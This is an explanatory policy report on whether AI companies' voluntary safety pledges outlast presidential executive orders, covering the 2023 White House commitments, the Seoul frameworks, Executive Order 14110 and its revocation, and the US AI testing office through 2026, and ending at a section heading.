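# Why company AI safety pledges might outlast presidential orders, and why they might not

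## Company pledges and presidential orders on AI since 2023

Since 2023, the United States has relied mostly on company pledges and executive orders to manage the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The pledges are public promises that companies building AI models have made about their own conduct, though no law required them to. Executive orders are written directives from the president to federal agencies. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one, but cannot revoke a company's pledge. The company itself can abandon or rewrite its pledge at any time.

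Company pledges and presidential orders address much the same risks. A frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or it might escape human control. In January 2025 a new president revoked the main federal order on these risks on his first day in office, but the pledges companies had made to his predecessor stayed in place, at least on paper.

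### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce a set of voluntary commitments. The fact sheet, which survives in an online archive of AI policy documents as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies agreed to:

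1. test models by red-teaming, a structured search for flaws and harmful behaviour, using both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against hackers and disloyal insiders;
4. give outsiders a reason to find and report weaknesses, for example through bounties;
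5. develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on the capabilities, limits and safety evaluations of each significant new model;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these commitments are far easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but hardly anyone outside the company can see how it guards the model's weights. The eighth commitment requires little that a company would not do for profit anyway. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the signatories on public evidence and found an average of 53%. They complain that the wording often leaves unclear what a company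 must do to satisfy a commitment. They also point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies, and that voluntary measures carry no penalties.

The text also limits commitments that mention particular models to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so these commitments covered no model released by the day of signing. Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Wang and colleagues found that the White House changed the scope for this second round to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Without the change, a company that never reached the industry's frontier would have promised very little.

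The companies stated that they "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force." The pledges have no expiry date and are not tied to any president's term. The clause does not specify whose regulations count, so it is debatable whether a state law could end part of the pledge. California's SB 53, which has required large developers to publish a safety framework since 1 January 2026, is the obvious candidate, though it covers only some of the eight subjects.

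When the White House announced the second round of pledges, it called them a "bridge to government action." Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the pledges were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding regulation. Apple became the sixteenth and last signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Elon Musk's company xAI never publicly appeared among the signatories.

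### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

xAI did sign the next set of promises. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 organisations, and the UK government's page of the same title (2024) records that others had joined by 7 February 2025. The two groups of 16 are easy to confuse. Nine companies belong to both. The rest of the Seoul group consists of xAI and six organisations from outside the United States, among them Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai.

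The Seoul signatories went beyond the 2023 list by each promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's policy on testing its most capable models and on what it will do if they prove dangerous. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. It also had to explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk down, which was a greater potential sacrifice than anything companies had promised the White House.

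They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they published the changes and gave reasons. They restated all eight of the 2023 commitments, in nearly the same words, as "current best practices." Nine of the White House signatories had made the same promises again, this time to two foreign governments, eight months before a new US administration took office.

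Some companies already had a framework. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers with published frameworks following the Seoul summit, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Their common design combines capability thresholds, tests for whether a model has crossed one, and a stated consequence if it has.

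Law now covers some of this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to maintain such a framework and to send regulators each update. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within thirty days. Anthropic now keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary and which may go further than the law or differ from it.

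### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first company pledges. Most of the order directed federal agencies to write guidelines, study risks and hire staff, but Section 4.2 applied directly to companies. As printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a large, broadly trained model that performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or the economy.

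Such a company had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs and how it protected them, and about who held the model's weights and how it secured them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests and describe what it had done in response. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on such tests, the company had to report the results of whatever tests it had chosen to run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events and self-replication.

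The order also set thresholds to apply until the Secretary defined better ones. The reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second and very fast internal connections had to report the clusters' existence and location. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

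Section 4.2 required companies to report, but it did not stop them from training or releasing a model, however badly the model did in tests. It still went further than the pledges because it was compulsory. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Critics thought this stretched the Act too far. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that the Act concerns concrete supply and production crises and did not authorise some of the order's provisions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen objected to burdening American companies while China went ahead.

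According to the White House, by late July 2024 agencies had reported completing on schedule every task the order made due within 270 days. It is much harder to judge how well the companies' reporting worked, because the exchanges were confidential and little about them has become public.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office and 448 days after Biden had signed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a batch of Biden's orders together. The reporting duty and unfinished rulemaking stopped that day. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that completed work would probably stay in place unless agencies set out to replace it. Alexandra Reeve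 Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, put it more strongly in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, saying the order's work was done "whether or not it's rescinded." That is fair for the studies and guidelines, but it cannot be right for the reporting duty, which had value only while companies had to keep reporting.

Three days later Trump signed his own order, number 14179, which he built on in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register. Another order in June 2026 asked companies to submit new models for government review, which remains voluntary.

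### The pledges after the revocation

Wang and colleagues observe that nobody undid the companies' 2023 commitments when the order was revoked, and that no company formally withdrew. By their own terms, the commitments were to last until regulation replaced them, so they had no reason to lapse when the revocation removed the closest thing to federal AI regulation. But the companies had made their promises to an administration that was now out of office, and its successor had campaigned against its AI policy.

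Between the November 2024 election and the inauguration, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories about their pledges for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only three gave a clear answer. Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would keep the commitments, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI or working with the new administration. The article includes no reply from the other seven. The lack of a clear answer is weak evidence that a company intended to quit, since companies had obvious reasons not to praise a departing president's programme to an incoming one. But it does suggest that most signatories saw little to gain from repeating the promise in public.

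Observers disagreed about what would happen to the voluntary commitments under Trump. Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, expected that he would "not honor the voluntary commitments in full." She predicted that the federal government would put less pressure on companies to act in the public interest, and that safety and compliance would become lower priorities. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute had never thought the commitments "game-changing," and expected the main loss to be openness, because the White House would stop pressing companies to describe their training data and how they handle risks. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of the areas the commitments covered, even if the formal commitments disappeared.

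Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, told the IAPP that he expected the revocation to embolden companies to pause their adoption of safety measures. He said the industry had long argued that companies could adopt many principles of AI governance voluntarily, and that the country was now "in the middle of a live experiment to see if this is true."

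In March 2025 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies' policy pages, noticed that Anthropic's account of its White House commitments was no longer on the company's website. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that this was not "a change in substance" and that the company still followed the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). By 28 August 2025 Anthropic was listing the White House commitments fourth among eight sets of voluntary promises. Government-backed pledges returned in a new form in September 2026, when six companies signed a Joint Commitment with Trump, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

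### Three senses of durability

Whether Anthropic's pledge lasted through March 2025 depends on what one counts as the pledge. Durability has three senses, and a promise can survive in one while failing in another.

The first sense concerns the *text*, or whether the words are still public and the company has not retracted them. The second concerns *strength*, or how much the words require. The third concerns *conduct*, or whether the company does what the words describe. Anthropic's text disappeared for a time, but if Clark was right, the conduct continued. xAI kept its framework but weakened it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the February and August versions and finds that "would" had become "may" in one commitment after another, so xAI was no longer promising to take those precautions. A reader who checked only whether xAI still had a framework would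 have missed the change.

To track changes in text and strength, Zhu takes every commitment in an old version of a framework, looks for its counterpart in the new version, and classes it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. Relocated commitments have moved to a companion document or into a list of non-binding recommendations. This method cannot show whether a company does what it committed to, and in many cases no other method available to outsiders can either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might guard its model weights well and publish no evidence of it.

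A pledge can also fail in three ways. In a *breach*, the company violates a pledge that is still in force. In a *revision*, it rewrites the pledge, openly or otherwise. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and Anthropic explained the change. In a *lapse*, the company lets the pledge fall out of use without saying so. It would have been a lapse if Anthropic's page had stayed down, Clark had said nothing, and the company had done no further work on the commitments.

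Executive orders fail more abruptly than company pledges. Order 14110 lost all its legal force in a day, and companies no longer had a duty to report. Only the work that agencies had already finished remained.

### The cost of keeping a pledge: an illustration

Why would a company keep a promise that nobody can compel it to keep? A simple comparison of costs helps to organise the possible answers. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms for an AI company. Suppose that a company keeps a pledge while

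*c* < *pL* + *k*

Here *c* is the cost of keeping the pledge, such as the sales lost when testing delays a release. *p* is the chance that someone notices a breach, and *L* is the company's loss if someone does. Their product is the expected loss from being caught. The last term, *k*, is the cost of changing internal routine by rewriting procedures, reassigning staff and overruling the people whose job is to carry out the pledge. A company incurs *k* whether or not anyone outside notices the breach.

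With invented figures, let *c* be $20 million, *p* 0.3, *L* $50 million and *k* $8 million. A breach then has an expected cost of $15 million plus $8 million, or $23 million, so keeping the pledge is cheaper. If the government loses interest, fewer people are watching and *p* falls to 0.2, the expected cost of a breach drops to $18 million. The company now does better by breaking the pledge, even though neither the pledge nor the company's opinion of it has changed.

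Most of the disagreement among observers in 2024 and 2025 can be described in these terms. Trivedi expected less pressure for transparency, which means a lower *p*. Turner Lee and Venkatasubramanian expected a government that would no longer mind much if companies fell short, which lowers *L* as well. Zweifel-Keegan's optimism depends on a low *c*. If companies would invest in security and testing for their own reasons, keeping those pledges costs them almost nothing extra, and even a weak threat of exposure is enough. His argument is convincing for the cheap commitments, but much less so for the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model, where *c* could be the revenue from a company's main product.

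The formula treats *L* as a single loss, although customers, employees, investors and courts react to different things and at different speeds. It also omits that competition can raise *c* from one month to the next, and that some executives may keep a promise because they think it is right.

The larger omission is that a company can rewrite its pledge instead of breaching it. Suppose the company in the example announces a weaker version. Everyone who cares will notice, so *p* is 1, but critics can accuse the company only of lowering its standards, not of breaking its word, so *L* might be $5 million. Adding the same $8 million for changed routines gives $13 million, which is less than the $20 million cost of keeping the pledge and the $23 million cost of breaching it. A company that would never have risked a breach therefore revises its pledge, and can truthfully say it has broken no promise.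 The Seoul signatories made this easier from the start by writing the right to revise into the commitments, on the sole condition that they explain the changes publicly.

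## How executive orders end and what survives them

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order more easily than a company can escape a pledge, which it must either rewrite in public or break and hope that nobody notices. White House staff review the orders still in force and pick out the ones the new president wants gone, often after consulting the agencies that carry them out. The president then signs a new order revoking them by number. This requires no vote or notice period, and the president does not have to give reasons. Order 14110, Biden's order on AI risks, was one of a long list of orders revoked together this way.

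Revoking an executive order ends its instructions to agencies, but it does not undo what they did while following them. To undo that work, the new president has to order the agencies to review it. Trump did so three days after revoking Order 14110, when his Order 14179 directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

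How much an agency can undo depends on what it has produced. It can withdraw guidance about as freely as it issued it. It can take a finished report off its website, but it cannot recall copies already in circulation. A final rule has its own legal force, so it stays in effect after a president revokes the order that prompted it. To repeal the rule, the agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the serious ones and issue a new rule with reasons that a court can examine, which can take a year or more.

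Courts sometimes protect a programme that never went through rulemaking. In 2012, under President Barack Obama, the Department of Homeland Security created DACA, a programme that shielded from deportation certain immigrants who had come to the country as children. Trump's first administration tried to end it, but the Supreme Court blocked the attempt in 2020 in *DHS v. Regents of the University of California*. Foster quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning in *Persistent unilateral action*, a 2024 article on why some presidential policies survive hostile successors. The programme's defenders had pointed to the careers, businesses and families that people had built in reliance on it, and to a possible loss of $215 billion in economic activity over ten years. Roberts accepted that the department might decide other concerns outweighed all this, but he wrote that weighing them was the department's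 job and "the agency failed to do it."

After the ruling, the department could still end DACA if it justified the decision properly, but Trump's term ran out before the department did so. The law behind the ruling, the Administrative Procedure Act, applies to agencies but not to the president, so nobody could have used it to make Trump explain why he revoked Order 14110.

### How often presidents revoke orders

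Presidents revoke few executive orders, even though doing so is easy. In *Executive action that lasts* (2024), the political scientists Lowande and Poznansky examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. They set aside ceremonial orders, such as those that create medals or close offices for a holiday, and found that presidents had never revoked 74% of the rest.

Lowande and Poznansky mainly wanted to know whether an order's content affects its survival. Some orders have what they call immutable outcomes, results that revoking the order cannot reverse. For example, if an order has already led the government to sell a piece of land, revoking it does not return the land. Revoking such an order would only be a gesture, so they expected presidents to do it less often.

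The researchers classed an order as immutable if it released assets or people that the government could not recover (as when it declassifies a secret), physically moved or altered property, or assigned assets or people to a specific purpose. About 41% of orders qualified. Text-matching software classified 63% of the orders, and the researchers read the rest without knowing the date or the president. In a consistency check, different raters agreed 89% of the time.

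Presidents had revoked 30% of the mutable orders and 21% of the immutable ones. Lowande and Poznansky then estimated the chance that a president revokes an order during the next full presidential term, which excludes later revocations that clear out very old orders. The average was 11%. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the opposing party, about 3 points higher if the original president's party had controlled Congress, and 6.6 points lower if the order had immutable outcomes. Even adding the full 4.5 points to the average gives a risk of only about 15.5%, so the large majority of orders survive a term under a president from the opposing party.

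That figure is not much use for predicting what will happen to a famous order, because the data include many directives that few voters have heard of and that an opposing president has little reason to seek out and revoke. The two researchers also acknowledge that they recorded what an order told the government to do and assumed that the government did it.

An executive order's effects can outlast the order itself. In 2015 Obama ordered police forces to return certain surplus military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. Within six months every agency that held such equipment had removed it from its inventory. The Defense Department had no use for most of it and scrapped much of it. In Michigan, the National Guard destroyed the old armoured vehicles in target practice. When Trump revoked Obama's order in full in 2017, the vehicles no longer existed, and the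 amount of military equipment in police hands did not generally rise.

Until the early 1950s, most executive orders had direct consequences for government property or staff. Since the Reagan administration, about one in five have. Modern presidents mostly use orders to start a process or change how agencies run, and a successor can stop a process at any point before it finishes.

### The politics of revocation

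How long an order lasts depends on politics as well as content. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used survival analysis, which studies how long things last, on the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. According to Foster's summary of this and later work by Thrower, an order's prospects depend on the issuing president's standing with Congress, how close that president was politically to the current one, and how firmly the order rested on a statute. Orders issued under divided government, when the opposing party holds at least one chamber of Congress, last longer. Thrower's explanation is that presidents who face a hostile Congress write more moderate orders, which give their successors less to object to.

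Lowande and Poznansky reproduced Thrower's main results. They also found that such survival models produce quite different results depending on their setup, so they preferred the simpler question of what happens in the next term. The effect of divided government appeared in that analysis too, though mostly among the mutable orders.

Foster offers a different account, in which what counts is who wants the policy. He builds a two-stage model with two opposed interest groups, one on the left and one on the right, each of which spends money to shift what politicians want. If a president's own preferred policy is *p*, where lower numbers are further left, the president ends up aiming for

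*p* + *k*<sub>R</sub> − *k*<sub>L</sub>

Here *k*<sub>R</sub> and *k*<sub>L</sub> are the amounts that the right-leaning and left-leaning groups spend. Congress responds to spending in the same way. In the first stage, a strong left-leaning group can get Congress to pass a law. A weak one has to settle for what a sympathetic president can do alone, and the model limits how far the president can move policy. In the second stage, an opposing president and Congress take over and want to move policy back.

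Each group's budget in the second stage depends on the policy left by the first. This is *policy feedback*, in which a policy creates or strengthens groups that later defend it. The group can hold off a reversal if the president's action has made it rich enough, but without feedback the action falls. Foster concludes that executive orders are short-lived partly because they tend to serve groups that were too weak to get a law passed. He does not deny that laws are also harder to repeal.

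His two contrasting examples are abortion funding abroad and cannabis. The Mexico City policy, which Ronald Reagan introduced in the 1980s, denies US funds to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. Since then, Democratic presidents have rescinded it and Republican presidents have restored it. People on both sides feel strongly about the policy, but its years in force under Republicans have never created a group powerful enough to stop Democrats from reversing it.

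Federal tolerance of state-legal cannabis, by contrast, continued after the memoranda behind it were withdrawn. Colorado and Washington State voted in 2012 to legalise recreational use, which federal law still prohibited. Obama's Justice Department could have sued the states or sent in agents, but it instead issued a memorandum that left enforcement mostly to state and local authorities. A legal industry grew up, with jobs, tax revenue and lobbyists. In January 2018 Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, withdrew that memorandum and an earlier one. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not favoured legalisation in 2012, responded by blocking Justice Department nominees for three months. He relented after receiving a promise that the department would leave Colorado's industry alone. Foster reports that as of January 2020 the department had not evidently resumed enforcement.

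One case study cannot establish how often this happens, and public opinion on cannabis was already shifting. But the example shows that a presidential policy can survive formal reversal if someone influential has come to depend on it.

### Why Order 14110 did not survive

Republicans controlled the House of Representatives when Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Based on the historical pattern, divided government should have improved the order's chances of lasting, but neither explanation for that pattern fits this order well. Republicans did not regard it as moderate, and their 2024 platform promised to repeal it. Its statutory basis was also open to attack, because critics thought Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act.

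The content of Order 14110 was mutable too. Lowande and Poznansky do not count an order as immutable merely because it creates a commission or asks for recommendations, even if those might eventually lead to something permanent. Most of the order consisted of such instructions. The part that directly affected companies required them to report on training runs and safety tests, but the Commerce Department had not finished turning that requirement into a final rule. To undo a final rule, the new administration would have had to go through rulemaking again or ask Congress to strike the rule down. Because there was no final rule, the president could end the requirement with a signature. Officials kept what they had already learned from the companies' reports, but that knowledge goes out of date when the companies train their next models.

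The reporting duty also did not create a group with much to lose from repeal. The companies that had to report bore the burden, while the benefit, a better-informed government, was spread thinly across the public. Nobody had opened a business or hired a workforce because of it. Safety organisations valued the duty, but they had wanted something like it beforehand, and the order had not made them noticeably richer or stronger. Support for the duty also had only 448 days to build, whereas more than five years passed between the Colorado and Washington votes and Sessions's attempt to reverse course.

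### The institute that outlived the order

Biden's AI policy left one institution behind, the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department created it at his direction in November 2023 (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It sits within NIST and tests advanced models. Because the department had set it up, revoking Order 14110 did not close it. An administration that wanted it gone would have had to cut its staff or disband it separately.

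In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute looked likely to face deep cuts. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, known as DOGE, was dismissing probationary employees across the government, and most of the institute's staff were probationary. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2025) that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive, and Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned that cuts would damage the government's ability to study AI risks. By early March the institute had avoided the cuts. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credits opposition in Congress, general support in the tech industry and the staff's technical expertise. Musk's own company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the institute.

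The industry's support is the nearest thing to policy feedback that Biden's AI policy produced. The evidence is thin, since Axios gives its three reasons in one sentence and does not rank them. But companies clearly gain from such an office. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told CNN that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A company that sells its models to banks and government departments has good reason to find that out before release.

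The institute survived with new priorities. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." But CAISI kept testing models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

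Its first agreements with developers, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 under Biden, also remained in force. The Commerce Department had renegotiated them to match Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI action plan. On 5 May 2026 the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

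Biden's government therefore had two ways of learning about unreleased models. The compulsory one ended on the day Trump took office, but the voluntary one lasted, and more companies joined it. The voluntary agreements did not depend on Order 14110, so its revocation did not affect them, and they required so little of the companies that none had an obvious reason to leave. Requiring so little also makes the agreements weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has any legal duty to listen to CAISI. A company could therefore ignore a test result it disliked.

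Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* (CNN, August 2026) that CAISI deleted the May announcement from its website within days, at the White House's request. The White House wanted it removed because it would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign.

### The order of June 2026 and its abandoned draft

That order grew out of alarm about cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic had said that its new model, Mythos, was too good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses to release publicly. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. The White House called it off about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

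*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had until recently been Trump's adviser on AI, telephoned the president that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly passed on a fear within the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies down in their race with China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead.

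Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed Order 14409 in private. News reports disagree about how much had changed, particularly whether the abandoned draft would have made reviews mandatory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* says the earlier version had "stricter requirements." Its source credits Sacks with securing a voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory one, and says Sacks and another official had pressed for language ruling out compulsory licences. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* says the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

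The draft order that Politico published on 22 May differs little from the one Trump signed. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who analysed the draft before the signing, found that its review was voluntary and that it contained a clause ruling out licences. Trump later signed that clause with the same wording. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, written on the day of the cancelled ceremony, also describes a voluntary scheme, citing several people familiar with a version from the previous 24 hours. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the draft and the signed order nearly identical. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference, a cut in the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30.

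The draft that Trump refused to sign on 21 May almost certainly made reviews voluntary. Some officials may well have wanted mandatory reviews, but they had either lost that argument before the leaked version was written or reopened it afterwards and lost again.

Cutting the review period by two thirds still matters to companies, because it makes it easier for them to agree to a review. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day review is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving market, since a developer that takes part releases its model later than one that does not. They also consider it an open question whether CAISI has the resources to review every model that might be waiting in a 90-day period, and cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months.

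Under the signed text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the period ends when those partners get the model. Federal agencies had 60 days to work out the details with the companies.

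The order sets no penalty for companies that decline to take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the order as a continuation of the voluntary commitments that Biden's White House obtained in 2023, with a new focus on cybersecurity. It also warns that companies that decline may find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. A president could use contracts or the choice of partners to put pressure on a company.

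Judged by research on older orders, this one is about as easy to revoke as an order can be. It sells no property and creates no final rule, and the next president could end it with a signature. The clause against licensing is no more permanent, since it only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into this order. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could sign a stricter order if a statute allowed it. But revoking the order would take away very little, because it imposes no duties on companies.

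The order might gain defenders in time. It would help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get advanced models for their own defence, and they would have something to lose if they came to rely on early access. For now, the people who want the policy to last are asking for a law. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI both told Roll Call that Congress should make the reviews mandatory. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, supported the order and said he would go further, with a bill he had introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Frazier and Rozenshtein drew a similar conclusion from the cancelled ceremony, arguing that stability has to come from Congress as long as a phone call can stop an order.

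### CAISI after the June order

Congress has not yet passed such a law. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not released it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what participating companies had agreed to do.

CAISI lost much of its public role in the same months. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in June the administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order. An assessment of a Chinese model still came out in mid-June, according to the office's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Gold reports that the White House also barred CAISI from meetings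 with other agencies, and that some officials wanted the NSA to take over the testing. CAISI had roughly 30 staff, about a third as many as its British counterpart, and less than $15 million a year. One director left after four days in the spring, and in August a member of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask about the lack of a permanent one.

The office's long name on NIST's page is its third in three years. It follows a late-September order in which Trump renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). The page still lists voluntary agreements with developers among the office's tasks.

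CAISI's position within the government has become less clear. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices, a request that raised concerns about their independence. No president has revoked anything here, and CAISI has kept its agreements and testers, but it has lost some of its freedom to publish and act on its own judgement.

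CAISI is one of very few bodies outside the companies that test American models before release. As long as its reviews stay unpublished, customers, journalists and investors cannot use them to check whether a company has kept its pledges.

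## Reputation: what a company loses when it is seen to break its word

If customers stop buying from a company that breaks its promises, the company has a reason to keep its word no matter who is president. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much future business the company would lose and how much it would gain by breaking its promises.

### The value of being trusted

The standard economic account comes from Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They imagine a market in which no court enforces contracts and managers care only about money. A seller can promise a good product, deliver a worse one that is cheaper to make, and keep the difference. Buyers cannot judge the quality before they pay, but they find out afterwards and tell every other buyer. A seller that cheats once therefore loses all its future trade in that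 product.

Even this is not enough to keep sellers honest. Under perfect competition, the price just covers the cost of a good product, so an honest seller makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing by giving them up. Klein and Leffler conclude that sellers keep their promises only when buyers pay more than this price. The present value of the extra profit from all future sales has to exceed the one-time gain from cheating.

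Suppose that trust brings a company extra profit of *m* every year. Later income counts for less, so let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the value of next year's income relative to this year's. A company that breaks its word today loses *m*δ next year, *m*δ² the year after, and so on. The total loss is

*m*δ + *m*δ² + *m*δ³ + … = *m*δ/(1 − δ)

Let *m* be $10 million. If δ is 0.9, the loss is $9 million/0.1, or $90 million. If δ is 0.5, it is $5 million/0.5, or $10 million. A company that could gain $40 million by breaking a pledge would keep it if δ is 0.9 and break it if δ is 0.5, even though its customers value its honesty equally in both cases.

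δ depends on both interest rates and whether the company expects business to continue on similar terms. Interest rates would have to reach 100% a year to push δ down to 0.5 on their own. But an executive who thinks there is a 50% chance that the race to build the most powerful AI will end within a year, and leave today's customers unimportant, would also have a δ of about 0.5.

Anthropic has given investors some reason to think that its δ is low. In October 2026 it published its prospectus, the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic will need many paying customers to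 meet those commitments, so it cannot treat next year's sales as worthless.

The formula also assumes that customers never forgive. Klein and Leffler point out that cheating is more profitable when buyers forget, or when new buyers who have heard nothing keep arriving. If the customers in the example came back after two years, the loss at δ = 0.9 would fall from $90 million to $17.1 million. AI companies are gaining customers very quickly, and many of the new ones will never have heard of a pledge that a company dropped the year before.

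### When customers can punish a breach

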